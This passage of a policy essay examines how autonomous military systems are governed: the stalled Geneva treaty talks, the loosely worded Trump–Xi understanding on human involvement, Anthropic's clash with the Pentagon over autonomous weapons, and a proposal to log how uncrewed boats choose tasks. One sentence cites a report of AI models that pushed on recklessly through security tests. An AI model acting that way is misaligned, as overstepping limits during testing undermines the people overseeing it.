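Brazil, Mexico, Panama, Austria, Belgium, Ireland and New Zealand led the campaign for a binding protocol, which they wanted states to negotiate within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's reporting. Supporters of the protocol argued that the laws of war were not designed for automated decisions about targets. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and contended that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. It also cited its earlier paper asking the experts to balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

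In 2022 China proposed a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described as lethal, free of human intervention throughout, impossible to stop, indiscriminate and able to evolve beyond what people expect. Few armed forces would want a weapon that met all five criteria, so a government could support such a ban without giving up any weapon it planned to build.

The convention works by consensus, so the 98 supporters could not outvote the objectors. The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November with a mandate for the experts "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument in 2027 and 2028. JURIST reports that states will decide afterwards whether the instrument becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

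The Swiss ambassador who presided called this a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" (ICRC, 2026). The ambassador has a point, since the experts are now allowed to draft an instrument, not just its elements. But any member can still block a binding result in 2028, and the American and Russian positions give little reason to expect that both countries will have stopped objecting by then.

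Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one outside the convention, as states did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, after consensus talks had not produced what they wanted. Such a treaty binds only the states that join, and the United States, Russia and China never joined those two treaties. It can still affect other states, because manufacturers lose customers and allies have to agree on what they may do together. But a treaty on autonomous weapons without the largest military powers would not cover many of the boats that might encounter each other.

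### The understanding between Trump and Xi

In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. President Trump and Xi appear to have gone further in November 2026, though there is much less written record of it.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in a television interview that they had agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He referred to AI as "SI", for "super intelligence", the administration's preferred term. By September, the White House had already announced that the two leaders agreed on the term (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety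 channel*, 2026).

Bessent described the agreement in three ways, and the differences are large.

| Bessent's wording | What it would mean for the boats |
| --- | --- |
| "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" | A person takes part every time the boats change task |
| SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" | The boats may reorder their tasks, but not begin a major action by themselves |
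| No "major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" | The commander's order to sail is probably enough |

Read literally, the first version would rule out the arrangement in the strait, since nobody takes part in a decision the boats make at night with the radio down. The third would change almost nothing, because no armed force plans to let software start a major operation. "Involved" is equally vague, since it could describe an officer who examined the evidence for an hour or one who only pressed a button.

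Neither government appears to have published a text, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither has explained how the understanding will work. "Major action" has no known definition, and neither side has a way to check the software on the other's boats. At the same gathering, Trump opposed global AI rules while Xi called for keeping the technology under human control, according to *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026).

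The understanding may still be useful, because Chinese officials could cite it when demanding an explanation if an American boat behaved strangely near a Chinese base. The Americans would find it awkward to reply that nobody had been involved. For now, though, it is a political statement that one American official has reported, and no commander could use it to determine a mission's limits.

### When a supplier sets limits

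A company can also restrict what armed forces do with its software. Anthropic's Claude models were in use on classified American networks when the Pentagon began to demand contracts that allowed "any lawful use". Anthropic accepted most military uses but insisted on excluding mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In late February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company a deadline to drop these exclusions. It refused. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might endanger military systems. Anthropic challenged this in court.

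Anthropic's case on fully autonomous weapons was mainly about reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, used the term for weapons that take people out of the loop entirely and automate the selection and engagement of targets. He wrote that they might one day be critical to national defence, but that today's most advanced models were not reliable enough to run them, and he offered to work with the Pentagon on improving them.

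The Pentagon replied that it did not want weapons that operated without human involvement, and that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal. It objected to letting a private company decide which lawful operations the armed forces could carry out. A commander might discover mid-mission that a supplier considered the next step forbidden.

The Pentagon has the better argument about who should make the rules. Voters can remove a government that sets bad limits on weapons, while a company answers to its owners. A supplier also sees little of how its software is used in secret operations, and suppliers could impose conflicting rules. But a company is not obliged to sell a product for a purpose it considers unsafe, and it may know more than its customer about how the product fails. Anthropic's later report on models that pushed on recklessly through security tests supports the company's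 doubts about reliability. A buyer who dislikes a supplier's conditions can ordinarily go to another supplier, but the Pentagon went much further and treated the conditions themselves as a danger.

The dispute would hardly have affected the unarmed boats. A Claude model that reassigned them from the escort to the mine search would not have been selecting a target, so Anthropic's exception would not have applied. "Any lawful use" would also have permitted the change, because hardly any law governs the order in which a boat carries out its tasks.

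### Rules for targets and rules for tasks

The rules differ greatly in force, but they concentrate on the same moment, when a weapon selects something and attacks it.

| Rule | On choosing a target | On choosing a task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Law of attack | Distinction, proportionality and precaution | Constant care to spare civilians |
| Directive 3000.09 | Human judgment, testing and often senior review | Perhaps a new review if an armed system's intended missions change |
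| Senate committee's June text | Supervision, a way to stop the system, records of each selection | Perhaps an entry in the incident repository |
| Experts' draft of December 2025 | Context-appropriate judgement and control | No significant change to mission parameters without a person |
| Trump–Xi understanding | A person involved, at least in major actions | Unclear |

Civilian law has an exception, a rule about when to drop one task for another. Under the law of the sea, states must require the master of a ship to help people in danger when this is possible without serious risk to those aboard. The rule assumes a master, which an uncrewed boat does not have, and governments have not yet settled how it applies when the nearest vessel is uncrewed. The commander of the eight boats therefore had to decide this in the order, and allowed one boat to go and help.

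The gap is partly deliberate, and much of it is sensible. No treaty tells a human captain which of two ships to protect either. States have left such choices to commanders because they depend on the situation, and a law that ranked escorts above mine searches would often be wrong. With human subordinates, however, there are safeguards beyond the law. The captain can explain the choice afterwards, has a career to lose and was there to see that a ferry was due, whereas the boats' software can provide only the explanation that somebody designed it to record.

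A modest change would therefore be to require records of how a system chooses its tasks, as well as its targets. The Senate committee's text would require an armed boat to log why it fired at a speedboat, but not why it had left the supply ship an hour earlier. The second record is the one that matters to the families of the three sailors. Keeping it would take little extra work, because the software has already compared the options and only has to save the comparison.

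A rule on approval would need narrower limits, or it would cover every supply drone that changes its route. Lawmakers could limit it to tasks on which people's safety depends, whether or not the machine is armed. Before releasing a system for such a task, a named commander would have to state how far the software may reduce the protection the system provides, and tell the people who rely on that protection what the limit is. The supply ship's captain had a copy of the order for the eight boats only because their commander chose to send one.
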